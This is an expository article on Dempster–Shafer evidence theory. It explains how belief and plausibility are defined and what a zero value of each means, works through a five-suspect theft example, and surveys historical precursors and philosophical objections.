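# Belief and plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory, and what a value of zero means

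## How belief and plausibility are defined

Dempster–Shafer theory, or evidence theory, is a mathematical framework for reasoning under uncertainty, used in robotics, medicine, target tracking, auditing, risk analysis and other fields. It gives a proposition two numbers instead of a single probability. Belief measures how far the evidence supports the proposition, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open. The two numbers can differ widely, and they are easiest to misunderstand when one of them is zero. A belief of zero means that nothing in the evidence supports the proposition, though it may still be possible, and even quite plausible. Only a plausibility of zero means that the evidence rules it out. Writers on the theory disagree about whether belief or plausibility should replace probability when people learn something new, combine their evidence or have to act.

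In the 1960s Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, was trying to make sense of R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" method, which was meant to give probabilities for an unknown quantity without using prior probabilities. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, took an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping from each point of that space to a set of points in a second space. This gives each event in the second space a lower and an upper probability rather than a single probability. The lower value comes from the points whose sets lie entirely within the event, and the upper value from the points whose sets overlap it at all. Glenn Shafer studied Dempster's articles closely in the summer of 1971, as a doctoral student. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls renaming the lower probabilities "degrees of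 belief" in his resulting dissertation. His later book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), treats them as epistemic probabilities and takes Dempster's rule for combining independent bodies of evidence as fundamental. Jeff Barnett introduced the name "Dempster–Shafer" in a 1981 paper on computation, according to Dempster and Shafer's foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007).

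### Frame, mass and focal sets

An analysis starts from a question that has exactly one right answer. The frame of discernment, written Ω, is a list of mutually exclusive possible answers, which the theory assumes is complete. A proposition is a subset of Ω, and it is true when it contains the right answer. For example, "the culprit is Bob or Cal" is the set {Bob, Cal}. A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, so a case with five suspects has 32 propositions, including the empty set ∅ (a contradiction) and Ω itself (a certainty).

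The list is assumed to be complete, and that assumption can be wrong. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, notes that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw the scenario, and follows Shafer in treating the frame as something people construct from what they know at the time. Every belief or plausibility value, including zero, is relative to such a frame.

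The evidence spreads one unit of belief over the subsets of the frame. A mass function m gives each subset a number between 0 and 1, with

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, where A runs over all subsets of Ω.

The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the evidence commits to exactly the set A and to nothing more specific. For example, a mass of 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} belongs to the pair as a whole, and is not divided between Bob and Cal in unknown proportions. A set with positive mass is called a focal set.

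Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, uses a military example to show where masses can come from. One country is about to attack one of five targets in another, two cities and three bases. An ally reports that the target is either the first base or the first city. The communication link has a 0.1 probability of being out of order, in which case the report carries no information. The mass function therefore puts 0.9 on the pair and 0.1 on the whole frame of five targets. Neither the first base nor the first city receives any mass by itself, because the report doesn't distinguish between them.

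### From masses to belief and plausibility

The belief in A is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), where B runs over the subsets of A.

If the evidence points to B, and every answer in B is also in A, then the evidence supports A as well. Belief collects all support of this kind. The plausibility of A is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap A:

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), where B runs over the sets with B ∩ A ≠ ∅.

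A focal set is consistent with A if it shares at least one answer with A, whether or not it supports A. Denœux describes plausibility as the degree to which one fails to doubt a proposition. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes it as confidence that it is "not impossible" for the right answer to lie in A.

The two functions determine each other. Fix a proposition A and take any focal set B. Since B is not empty, either it shares an answer with A, or all of its answers lie outside A, which makes it a subset of "not A". It cannot do both. The focal sets of the first kind have total mass Pl(A), by the definition of plausibility, and the others have total mass Bel(not A), by the definition of belief. All the masses together add up to 1, so

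Pl(A) + Bel(not A) = 1, and hence Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

The plausibility of a proposition A is Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), so A is plausible to the extent that the evidence does not support its negation. Exchanging A and "not A" gives Bel(A) = 1 − Pl(not A).

Belief never exceeds plausibility, because every focal set inside A also overlaps A. The gap, Pl(A) − Bel(A), is the total mass of the focal sets that contain some answers in A and some outside it. This mass is consistent with both A and "not A" but supports neither.

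The derivation assumes m(∅) = 0, as in Shafer's book. Some versions of the theory, notably Philippe Smets's, allow positive mass on the empty set as a sign that the evidence is contradictory. For that case, Pichon gives the formula Pl(A) = Pl(Ω) − Bel(not A), where Pl(Ω) is below 1.

### Five suspects

A theft has five suspects: Ann, Bob, Cal, Dan and Eve. Dan and Eve have alibis, and the investigators take both as conclusive. The rest of the evidence is an electronic door log, which recorded one code at the time of the theft. The log may have been using any of three code tables that night, with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the first table the code is Ann's. Under the second it belongs to the office that Bob and Cal share. Under the third it is a master code that any of the suspects could have used, so that only the alibis narrow the field. The masses are

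m({Ann}) = 0.3, m({Bob, Cal}) = 0.5, m({Ann, Bob, Cal}) = 0.2.

Every other set has mass zero. The only focal set inside {Ann} is {Ann} itself, so the belief in her guilt is 0.3. She also belongs to {Ann, Bob, Cal}, which raises the plausibility of her guilt to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. No focal set lies inside {Bob}, so the belief in his guilt is zero, but he belongs to both {Bob, Cal} and {Ann, Bob, Cal}, so its plausibility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Cal's values are the same as Bob's. Dan and Eve appear in no focal set, so belief and plausibility are both zero for each of them.

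| Proposition | Belief | Belief in its negation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob or Cal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ann or Bob | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann, Bob or Cal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row the last two numbers add up to 1, as the duality requires. Four suspects have a belief of zero, but two of them, Bob and Cal, have a higher plausibility than Ann, the only individual suspect whom the evidence positively supports.

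The table also shows that belief does not add up in the way probability does. Bob and Cal each have belief zero, while "Bob or Cal" has belief 0.5. The cause is the focal set {Bob, Cal}, which lies inside the union of the two propositions without lying inside either of them. In general,

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B),

where a probability function would have an equals sign. Similar inequalities hold for any number of propositions. For k of them, A₁ to Aₖ,

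Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) Bel(∩ Aᵢ),

where I runs over the non-empty sets of indices from 1 to k, |I| is the number of indices in I, and the intersection takes the Aᵢ with i in I. Shafer proved that these inequalities, together with Bel(∅) = 0 and Bel(Ω) = 1, characterise belief functions on a finite frame: any function that satisfies them comes from some mass function. Plausibility functions obey the mirror-image inequalities, with unions and intersections exchanged and the sign reversed. For two propositions,

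Pl(A ∩ B) ≤ Pl(A) + Pl(B) − Pl(A ∪ B).

One can also work backwards from the beliefs to the masses. The formula is

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A − B| Bel(B), where B runs over the subsets of A,

and |A − B| is the number of answers that are in A but not in B. For the pair {Bob, Cal} it gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. For {Ann, Bob, Cal} it takes the belief in the trio, subtracts the beliefs in the three pairs and adds back the beliefs in the three individuals: 1 − (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5) + (0.3 + 0 + 0) = 0.2. Mass, belief and plausibility thus carry the same information in three forms, and a dispute about whether to use belief or plausibility is never a dispute about which of them records more of the evidence.

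### Probability and complete ignorance as special cases

Shafer calls a mass function "Bayesian" if every focal set contains a single answer. Each focal set then lies either inside A or outside it, so the focal sets that overlap A are exactly those inside A. Bel(A) and Pl(A) are therefore equal, and both are the ordinary probability of A, which is the sum of the masses of the answers in A.

Conversely, belief and plausibility coincide everywhere only when each focal set contains a single answer. If a focal set contains two answers, x and y, its mass counts towards the plausibility of {x} but not towards the belief in {x}, so the two functions differ there. Probability functions are the belief functions whose focal sets each contain a single answer. To describe the theft with a probability function, an investigator would have to split the 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} between the two men, although nothing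 in the log shows how. The split would also simplify the bookkeeping, since a probability function on five suspects has four free numbers, compared with up to thirty for a mass function.

The vacuous belief function, at the other extreme, puts all its mass on the whole frame: m(Ω) = 1. No smaller set contains Ω, so every proposition except Ω itself has belief 0. Every non-empty set overlaps Ω, so every proposition except the contradiction has plausibility 1. This is how the theory represents complete ignorance. Before the investigators of the theft have read the log or checked an alibi, the belief that Ann did it is 0, and so is the belief that she did not. Shafer counts this treatment of ignorance among the features that drew readers to his 1976 book.

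A Bayesian would commonly represent the same state with a uniform distribution, which gives each suspect probability 0.2 and the negation 0.8. Yager and Liu object that this mixes a lack of belief with disbelief. The uniform distribution also depends on how finely the frame is divided. In Denœux's example, two possibilities each have probability 1/2. If the second is split into two and all three get equal probability, the first falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about it. The vacuous belief function gives the first possibility belief 0 and plausibility 1 both before and after the split.

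### Zero in ordinary probability

People new to belief functions often interpret a belief of zero as they would a probability of zero. On a finite frame Ω, a probability function P satisfies P(Ω) = 1, and P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. These two rules determine much of what a probability of zero implies. For example, P could assign the five suspects 0.4 for Ann, 0.3 each for Bob and Cal, and 0 each for Dan and Eve.

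Zero passes to unions. For any two events,

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B),

so if A and B both have probability zero, their union has probability zero too. Dan has probability 0 and Eve has probability 0, and "Dan or Eve" must therefore have probability 0. Repeating the step extends the result to any finite number of events. One cannot assemble a probable proposition out of finitely many improbable ones if "improbable" means exactly zero.

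A probability of zero for A also means that "not A" has probability 1. The two exclude each other and together exhaust the frame, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Giving Dan probability zero therefore means being as certain as the function can express that he did not do it.

Then there is conditioning, the standard way to revise a probability function on learning that some event E is true. The formula is

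P(A | E) = P(A ∩ E) / P(E), for P(E) > 0.

If P(A) = 0, then A ∩ E also has probability zero because it is part of A, so the ratio is 0. Suppose the investigators learn that Ann is innocent. The event "not Ann" has probability 0.6, so Bob's and Cal's probabilities each rise from 0.3 to 0.5, while Dan's stays at 0. No amount of further information of positive probability would change Dan's probability. Denœux includes the requirement that zeros stay zero among those from which the formula follows.

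The formula requires P(E) > 0. If the investigators discover that both alibis were forged and that the thief was Dan or Eve, they have learned that an event of probability zero occurred, and the formula would divide 0 by 0. Denœux remarks that there is then no obvious way to reconcile the earlier beliefs with the discovery. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, in part because probability functions can assign zero to genuine possibilities.

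The standard examples of possible events with probability zero come from infinite spaces. Suppose a number is drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, so that the probability of landing in any stretch is the length of that stretch. A single point has length zero, so whichever number is drawn, an event of probability zero has happened. The same is true of endless coin tossing. The probability that the first n tosses match any given sequence of heads and tails is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, yet the coin must produce some sequence. In these spaces, a union of events with probability zero can have a positive probability. Under the usual axioms, the union has probability zero if the events are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The interval has too many points to number, and their union has probability 1.

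Even in ordinary probability, an event with probability zero can be possible, though only an infinite space makes this unavoidable. With belief functions, a possible event can have zero belief in a finite frame. According to lecture notes from NC State University (2022), Shafer's book and much of the later literature keep to finite frames. The frame for the theft has only five members. Bob has a belief of zero because the 0.5 from the log applies to him and Cal together, and the 0.2 applies to all three together, so neither counts toward belief in Bob alone.

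## What zero says in each of the two functions

Bob and Dan both have a belief of zero, but Bob is still a serious suspect and Dan is not. The masses show why. Belief and plausibility are both sums of the masses of focal sets, and every focal set has positive mass, so either sum is zero only if it has no terms. On a finite frame, therefore:

- Bel(A) = 0 exactly when no focal set lies inside A.
- Pl(A) = 0 exactly when no focal set overlaps A.

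A belief of zero means that no evidence specifically supports A. A plausibility of zero means that all of the evidence counts against A, because every focal set lies inside "not A", so the belief in "not A" is 1. People sometimes misread a plausibility of zero as a lack of evidence.

Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, describe belief as a scale from 0, "no evidence", to 1, "convincing evidence". Plausibility measures evidence against the proposition, with 0 meaning convincing evidence against it and 1 meaning none. *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (2013) also treats plausibility as a lack of evidence against a proposition. A plausibility of 1 therefore doesn't make a proposition certain. "Ann or Bob" has plausibility 1, because no focal set lies wholly outside it, but its belief is only 0.3. Of the 32 propositions about the theft, 12 have plausibility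 1, and only 4 of those have belief 1.

Zero belief in Bob means that no evidence supports Bob specifically. The door log bears on Bob, since half of the mass is on "Bob or Cal", but it bears equally on Cal. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, calls belief the "justified" specific support for a proposition and plausibility the greatest "potential" support that further information could give it. Dempster, quoted by Shafer, similarly describes the upper probability as the most probability that "may be related to outcomes in A". In Smets's example, a witness in a murder case says that the killer is male. The witness is reliable to degree 0.7, and the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, so the pair has a mass of 0.7 and each man alone has a belief of zero. If the police then clear Phil, the 0.7 passes to Tom, although the witness has added nothing.

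### Three kinds of unsupported proposition

If the belief in A is zero, the belief in "not A" can be anything from 0 to 1. Since Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), the plausibility of A can then be anything from 1 down to 0. The theft provides an example of each kind.

| Proposition | Belief | Belief in its negation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, before there is any evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, given the log and the alibis | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
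| Dan, given the log and the alibis | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is complete ignorance, which Shafer describes as "zero beliefs on both sides of a question". Smets argues that zero is the only value that fits this state. Suppose someone writes three propositions on slips of paper labelled A, B and C, and tells you only that exactly one of them is true. You have no reason to favour any slip, so all three have the same belief, α. You also have no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B", because you don't know what is written on the slips, so "A or B" has belief α too. But A and B exclude each other, so the belief in their union must be at least the sum of their beliefs, which is 2α. Hence α ≥ 2α, and α must be zero. A probability function cannot meet these conditions, because it would need α = 2α, which makes α zero, while the three probabilities have to add up to 1. A Bayesian would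 reject the second condition and give "A or B" twice the probability of C.

In the second row there is some evidence against the proposition and none for it. Testimony often has this effect. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, imagines that a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, reports that a limb fell on his car. If she is reliable, a limb fell, and if she isn't, her report carries no information. Her testimony justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of zero that no limb fell. The plausibility that no limb fell is 0.1. Shafer points out that a probability of zero for "no limb fell" would express certainty that a limb fell, but a belief of zero does not.

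Smets compares a similar case with a Bayesian calculation. A witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 says the killer is male. Before the testimony, the killer is equally likely to be male or female. The Bayesian calculation splits the remaining 0.3 evenly between the sexes, so "male" has probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and "not male" has 0.15. In the belief-function analysis, "not male" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. Smets argues that the even split would be relevant only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

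Dan, in the third row, has a plausibility of zero only because the investigators treat his alibi as conclusive. Suppose they instead trusted it to degree 0.99 and judged its reliability to be independent of the log. Dan could then be the thief only if the alibi was unreliable and the log was using the master-code table, so the plausibility of his guilt would be 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The belief in his guilt would still be zero, so a small doubt about the evidence can raise plausibility above zero without changing belief.

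All three rows have the same belief, so anyone who looks only at beliefs will confuse them. Beggs and Tucker's paper contains an example of this confusion. They represent a belief function on three options as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each option, and place the point according to the options' plausibilities. If the point lies on the side opposite a corner, the option at that corner has plausibility zero and can safely be dropped. But when the point is only close to that side, they suggest that designers could drop the option if the *belief* in it were small enough. In their own example of a car, if you know only that it has a single colour, "blue" and "not blue" each have a belief of zero, so the suggested rule would discard both, although one of them must be true. The diagram avoids this problem because it uses plausibilities, which are both 1 here, so the point falls halfway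 between the two options.

### A test for impossibility

If two propositions are impossible, then "one or the other" is impossible too. Any reading of zero as impossibility has to respect this.

Ruled-out propositions pass the test. Suppose that A and B both have plausibility zero, and that some focal set overlapped A ∪ B. It would share at least one answer with A ∪ B, and that answer would belong to A or to B. The focal set would then overlap A or overlap B, and no focal set does either. So no focal set overlaps A ∪ B, and Pl(A ∪ B) = 0. The inequality for plausibility gives the same result without mentioning masses:

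Pl(A ∪ B) ≤ Pl(A) + Pl(B) − Pl(A ∩ B) ≤ 0 + 0.

Beggs and Tucker use this second argument. In their setting it covers a wider class of functions, because they require the inequality only for pairs of propositions, not larger collections.

Two propositions can each have belief zero even when "one or the other" has belief above zero. Bob and Cal each have belief zero, for example, but "Bob or Cal" has 0.5. Northern Kentucky University lecture slides give the example of a sensor reading that supports {x, y} but neither {x} nor {y} alone. This happens whenever a focal set has two or more answers and contains no smaller focal set. Splitting such a set in two gives parts that each have belief zero, although the whole set has belief above zero. The difference is greatest under complete ignorance, when each of the five suspects has belief zero and "one of the five" has belief 1.

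*On the negation of a Dempster-Shafer belief structure* (2019) calls the union of all the focal sets the "core". A proposition is ruled out exactly when it shares no answer with the core. In the theft, the core is {Ann, Bob, Cal}, so the largest ruled-out proposition is "Dan or Eve", and everything that implies it is ruled out too. But the unsupported propositions in this case have no largest member. "Bob, Dan or Eve" and "Cal, Dan or Eve" are both unsupported, and adding any other suspect to either one gives it some support.

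A plausibility of 1 fails the corresponding test for certainty. If two propositions are certain, their conjunction must be certain too, as it is when both have belief 1. "Ann or Bob" and "Ann or Cal" both have plausibility 1, but they are both true only if Ann is the thief, which has plausibility 0.5.

### Zero mass

A mass of zero is a weaker condition than a belief of zero. It means only that no evidence is committed to exactly that set, which may still have positive belief because of focal sets inside it. In the theft, the full list of five suspects has mass zero because the alibis narrow every focal set to three suspects or fewer, yet the belief that one of the five did it is 1.

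The Northern Kentucky slides illustrate this with a diagnostic test. A patient has one of four conditions: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. The test puts a mass of 0.7 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}. If the other 0.3 stays on the whole frame, {hepatitis} and {hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones} both have mass zero, but the first has belief 0 and the second has belief 0.7 because it contains {hepatitis, cirrhosis}.

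A plausibility of zero implies a belief of zero, which implies a mass of zero, but neither implication holds in reverse. Of the 32 propositions about the theft, 29 have mass zero, 12 of those have belief zero, and four of those 12 have plausibility zero.

### Ruled out, impossible or left off the frame

Those four are "Dan", "Eve", "Dan or Eve" and the contradiction ∅. The contradiction has plausibility zero whatever the evidence, because the empty set shares no answer with any set. Dan has plausibility zero because of an alibi, and with other evidence the value would be different. Since both values are zero, one can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether the proposition contains an answer, as {Dan} does and ∅ does not.

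The analyst's choice of frame can blur this distinction. Shafer once tried to work out whether the section of his Kansas house with a concrete floor was older than the one with an oak floor. He also asked whether the partition between them stood on the concrete floor, and whether it had once been an outside wall. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, his evidence ruled out one, in which the oak section came first and the partition was a former outside wall standing on the concrete floor. He then built his frame from the other seven. On that frame the excluded combination is the empty set, just as a contradiction would be, although it is logically possible. The investigators of the theft could likewise have left Dan and Eve out of their frame. The values for Ann, Bob and Cal would be the same, but the frame would no longer show that evidence had excluded anyone.

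A possibility that nobody listed has neither a belief nor a plausibility, so it would be a mistake to enter it as zero. For example, if a cleaner with a copied key could have been the thief, no subset of the five suspects represents that proposition. Similarly, doctors who build a frame from the diseases known at a given time may later have to extend it. A frame can also be too coarse. Shafer notes that if the evidence suggests an inside job, the frame must distinguish insiders from outsiders, which a plain list of suspects may not do.

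Some versions of the theory allow for an answer that is missing from the list. Beggs and Tucker let the belief in the whole frame fall below 1 in case the list is incomplete, and Smets allows mass on the empty set, partly for the same reason. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended evidence theory can express a decision-maker's fear of events they cannot imagine, whereas probability theory is limited to possibilities already identified. These methods can express a general doubt about the list, but they cannot give the cleaner a plausibility until someone adds the cleaner to it.

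### Infinite frames

On an infinite frame there may be no focal sets. A uniform distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, for example, gives no mass to any single number. *Algebras of Information* (2017) notes that mass assignments work for simple random variables but not for more general uncertain information. The more general definition, as in the NC State University notes, uses a random set. The belief in A is the probability that this set lies inside A, and the plausibility of A is the probability that it overlaps A.

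Both readings of zero then become slightly weaker, because they hold only "except with probability zero", as in ordinary probability. Suppose a device draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the evidence places an unknown quantity somewhere between u and 1. The quantity could be exactly 0 only if u were 0. That draw is possible but has probability zero, so the value 0 has plausibility zero without being strictly excluded. Similarly, the interval from u to 1 lies inside {1} only if u is 1, so {1} has belief zero even though one possible interval lies inside it.

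The union of finitely many ruled-out propositions is also ruled out, but the union of infinitely many may not be. For example, on the frame of whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one valid belief function assigns 1 to every set that omits only finitely many numbers and 0 to every other set. It represents certainty that the number is larger than any limit one could name. Each individual number has plausibility zero, but "the number is even" has plausibility 1.

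Shafer (1979), in *Allocations of Probability*, studies two conditions that prevent this. The first, continuity, requires that when a sequence of propositions grows, the plausibility of their union is the limit of their plausibilities. Any countable collection of ruled-out propositions then has a ruled-out union. The uniform distribution satisfies continuity, but that guarantee does not reach its uncountably many points, which together have plausibility 1. The second condition, condensability, is stronger:

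Pl(A) = the least upper bound of Pl(B), where B runs over the finite subsets of A.

Under condensability, if every answer in A has plausibility zero, then so does every finite subset of A, and therefore so does A itself, even if A is infinite. Condensability thus fully restores the test, but it excludes the uniform distribution. Shafer considers condensability suitable for belief functions that represent empirical knowledge, and continuity suitable for beliefs that come from theoretical knowledge, such as knowledge of chances.

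## Shafer's view: zero belief means that nothing speaks for the proposition

Shafer thinks of a person's belief as a fixed quantity, parts of which the person commits to different propositions. The part committed to a proposition reflects how strongly the evidence favours that proposition in particular. The rest can stay uncommitted and need not go to the negation.

Shafer (1981) illustrates this in *Two Theories of Probability* with his Kansas house. An elderly neighbour told him that the house had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer had no evidence against this, and there were other remnants of the quarry nearby, but the neighbour was unsure and Shafer had doubts about the neighbour's memory. He therefore gave the claim a belief of 0.2 and its denial a belief of 0, and left the other 0.8 on the whole frame. A Bayesian, he notes, would have to divide all of the probability between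 the claim and its denial.

Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, gives every assertion three numbers: a probability for it, a probability against it and a probability of "don't know". For the quarry office they are 0.2, 0 and 0.8. In an ordinary probability function, the third number is absent or always zero.

One reason to leave the 0.8 uncommitted is that assigning it to the denial of the neighbour's claim would treat unreliable testimony as evidence against whatever it asserted. If the neighbour were less reliable and Shafer's belief in the claim fell to 0.1, Shafer's belief in the denial would rise to 0.9. If the report deserved no credence at all, Shafer would be certain that the house had never been a quarry office.

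A Bayesian avoids this absurdity by starting from a prior probability, which a worthless report leaves unchanged. Shafer doubts that people can usually carry out the rest of the Bayesian calculation. It requires the probability that the neighbour would behave exactly as he did, which shrinks as we count more details, such as his hesitations, as part of the evidence. Shafer concedes that the ratio of two such probabilities, one assuming that the claim is true and the other that it is false, avoids this problem, but he finds the ratio hard to judge directly when the evidence is complicated.

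Another item of evidence was that replacing the original outside wall would have been a pointless expense. Shafer therefore gave a belief of 0.8 to the proposition that the partition between the two old sections was that wall. The remaining 0.2 is the part of his belief that his limited understanding of building did not justify committing. It is not an estimate of how often builders replace such walls; if he had to guess, he would say in far fewer than 20% of cases. When he combined all five items of evidence about the house, his belief that the concrete-floored section came first was 0.98. His belief that the oak-floored section came first was still zero, because none of the evidence supported it, although its plausibility was 0.02.

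### From an unreliable witness to a random code

*Constructive Probability* (Shafer, 1981) gives these numbers a meaning by comparing evidence with a scale of "canonical examples", which are imaginary situations with known chances. In a Bayesian's examples, chance produces the truth, as in a draw from an urn, while in Shafer's it determines whether a message is reliable, or what it means.

The simplest example is a witness like Betty, the friend who reports that a limb has fallen on Shafer's car. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, sets out a version of her story formally, with a tree in place of the limb. Betty is in one of two states, reliable or unreliable, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. The frame contains two answers, "fell" and "did not fall". Her statement connects the two lists through a mapping Γ, which gives the answers that remain possible in each state:

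Γ(reliable) = {fell}

Γ(unreliable) = {fell, did not fall}

The belief in A is the total chance of the states s for which Γ(s) lies inside A. Only the first state maps inside {fell}, and neither maps inside {did not fall}, so the beliefs are 0.9 and zero, respectively.

This zero depends on what "unreliable" means. If 0.02 of the 0.1 were the chance that Betty was deliberately saying the opposite of the truth, that state would map to {did not fall} and give it a belief of 0.02. By assigning zero, Shafer judges that if Betty is unreliable, her testimony is no evidence either way.

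The 0.9 is the frequency of reliable witnesses in Shafer's experience of people like Betty, none of whom had ever told him that a tree had fallen on his car. It does not measure how often trees fall on cars. The 0.1 is the frequency of unreliable witnesses, which can differ from the frequency of false reports because an unreliable witness can be right by luck. If a second friend, Sally, independently gives the same report and is just as reliable, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The belief that the tree fell rises to 0.99, and the belief that it did not stays at zero.

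A witness of this kind can represent only evidence that points to a single proposition. For evidence that might mean several different things, Shafer imagines a message in a randomly chosen code:

1. Someone who knows the right answer chooses a true statement of the form "the answer is in L", where L is a subset of the frame.
2. A second person picks a code at random from a list c₁, …, cₙ, where cᵢ has chance pᵢ, and sends the statement in that code.
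3. The recipient knows the list and the chances, but not which code the sender picked. Decoding the message with cᵢ gives "the answer is in Aᵢ".
4. The mass of a set A is the total chance of the codes that decode the message to A:

m(A) = Σ pᵢ, where i runs over the codes with Aᵢ = A.

The belief in A is then the total chance of the codes under which the message implies A. The door log in the theft example, with its three code tables, works this way.

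The most disputable step is that the recipient keeps using the original chances of the codes after the message arrives, discarding only the codes that lead to a contradiction. Shafer acknowledges that one could refuse to do this and instead treat the true message as an unknown parameter. A Bayesian might say, for example, that if Ann was a very unlikely thief to begin with, an entry that the first table decodes to her name makes it less likely that the log used that table. On Shafer's approach, an opinion about Ann needs its own evidence, which the investigators can assess and add to the analysis separately. If they have no such evidence, the chances of the code tables stay the same.

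### Older scales that start from no evidence

Scales of this kind are older than Bayesian inference. In 1699 George Hooper, an English clergyman, published two rules for testimony, which Shafer describes as simple examples of Dempster's rule. If two independent witnesses with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ report the same event, the degree of belief in the event is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), as with Betty and Sally. If one witness only passes on what the other said, the degree of belief is p₁p₂.

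Hooper's second rule shows why zero on such a scale cannot mean impossibility. A report that passes through ten people, each with a reliability of 0.9, justifies a belief of about 0.35. After fifty people the belief is about 0.005, and it approaches zero as the chain grows. A long chain of hearsay gives almost no support for the event, but it isn't evidence that the event didn't happen. Shafer reasoned in much the same way about his neighbour. He multiplied the 0.2 for the report by 0.4 for his speculation that a quarry office would have had a concrete floor, and got a belief of 0.08 that the concrete section came first.

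In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli combined independent arguments by multiplying the chances that each was invalid, and he insisted that the probabilities for and against a proposition do not always add up to 1. Shafer suggests that one can regard him as the founder of the theory of belief functions. Shafer also adapts an example from Johann Heinrich Lambert, who wrote on the subject in 1764. Suppose that every employee of a firm has a key, and that a device reports that a visitor is an employee. The report is true with chance s and false with chance 1 − s. If it is true, the visitor has a key. If it is false, the visitor is not an employee but may still have a key. The belief that the visitor has a key is therefore s, and the belief that the visitor has no key is zero, because even a false report would not prove anything about the key.

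In the late 1940s the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by "potential surprise", the surprise a person would feel if a proposition turned out to be true. Levi (1981), in *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer*, credits Shackle with the first systematic study of degrees of belief and disbelief. Potential surprise is a degree of disbelief, and the degree of belief in a proposition is the surprise its negation would cause. Someone with no evidence either way would find neither the proposition nor its negation surprising, and so would have zero belief in both.

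Shackle also required that the propositions a person positively believes be consistent with one another and include everything that follows from them. A proposition and its negation can therefore both have zero belief, but at most one can have positive belief. Belief functions satisfy this condition when their focal sets are nested, each inside the next. Two nested sets always share an answer, so one can't support a proposition while the other supports its negation. Shafer pointed out in his 1976 book that these belief functions have the same structure as Shackle's measure.

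The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in the 1970s between "Pascalian" and "Baconian" probability. Zero means disproof on the Pascalian scale, which is that of ordinary probability, but only an absence of proof on the Baconian scale. Cohen graded hypotheses by the relevant tests they had passed, so an untested hypothesis and its negation could both have a value of zero. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, distinguishes likelihood, which captures the balance of the evidence, from support, which captures its weight. Participants in that study used belief functions to express how far one to three pieces of evidence justified a conclusion in imaginary legal cases.

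The philosopher John Norton has since argued that additivity prevents ordinary probability from having a zero of this kind, because it leaves no value to represent a lack of any evidence for or against a proposition. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, he therefore describes additivity as a decision to let degrees range from belief to disbelief instead of from belief to ignorance.

In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton criticises the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's answer to the question of why there is anything at all. Only one possible world is empty, while infinitely many contain something. With no reason to favour any of them, van Inwagen spread the probability roughly evenly, which gave the empty world a probability of zero, and concluded that its existence is as improbable as anything can be. Norton calls this a fallacy because it draws a very strong conclusion from almost no information.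 The vacuous belief function would give both "there is nothing" and "there is something" a belief of zero and a plausibility of 1, so van Inwagen's conclusion would not follow.

Norton's argument supports Shafer's claim that additive measures cannot represent ignorance, but not the claim that belief functions are the right replacement. Norton holds that no single calculus of evidence applies everywhere, and that the facts of a subject must justify the calculus used for it. He also criticizes attempts to extend probability to difficult cases by replacing additive measures with "superadditive" ones, a class that includes belief functions.

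### Levi's objection and the alibi

Isaac Levi objects to Shafer's theory because a proposition and its negation can both have positive degrees of belief. He does not object to both having the value zero. Levi takes Shafer's 1976 book to mean that a person has a positive degree of belief in a proposition exactly when the person believes it. In the theft example, the belief that Ann is guilty is 0.3 and the belief that she is not is 0.5, so on this reading the investigators believe both. The contradiction "Ann is guilty and not guilty" always has a belief of zero, so they do not believe it, but Levi does not think this is enough to make their beliefs acceptable. Even Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who allowed people to believe several things without believing everything that follows from them together, did not allow them to believe a claim and its negation.

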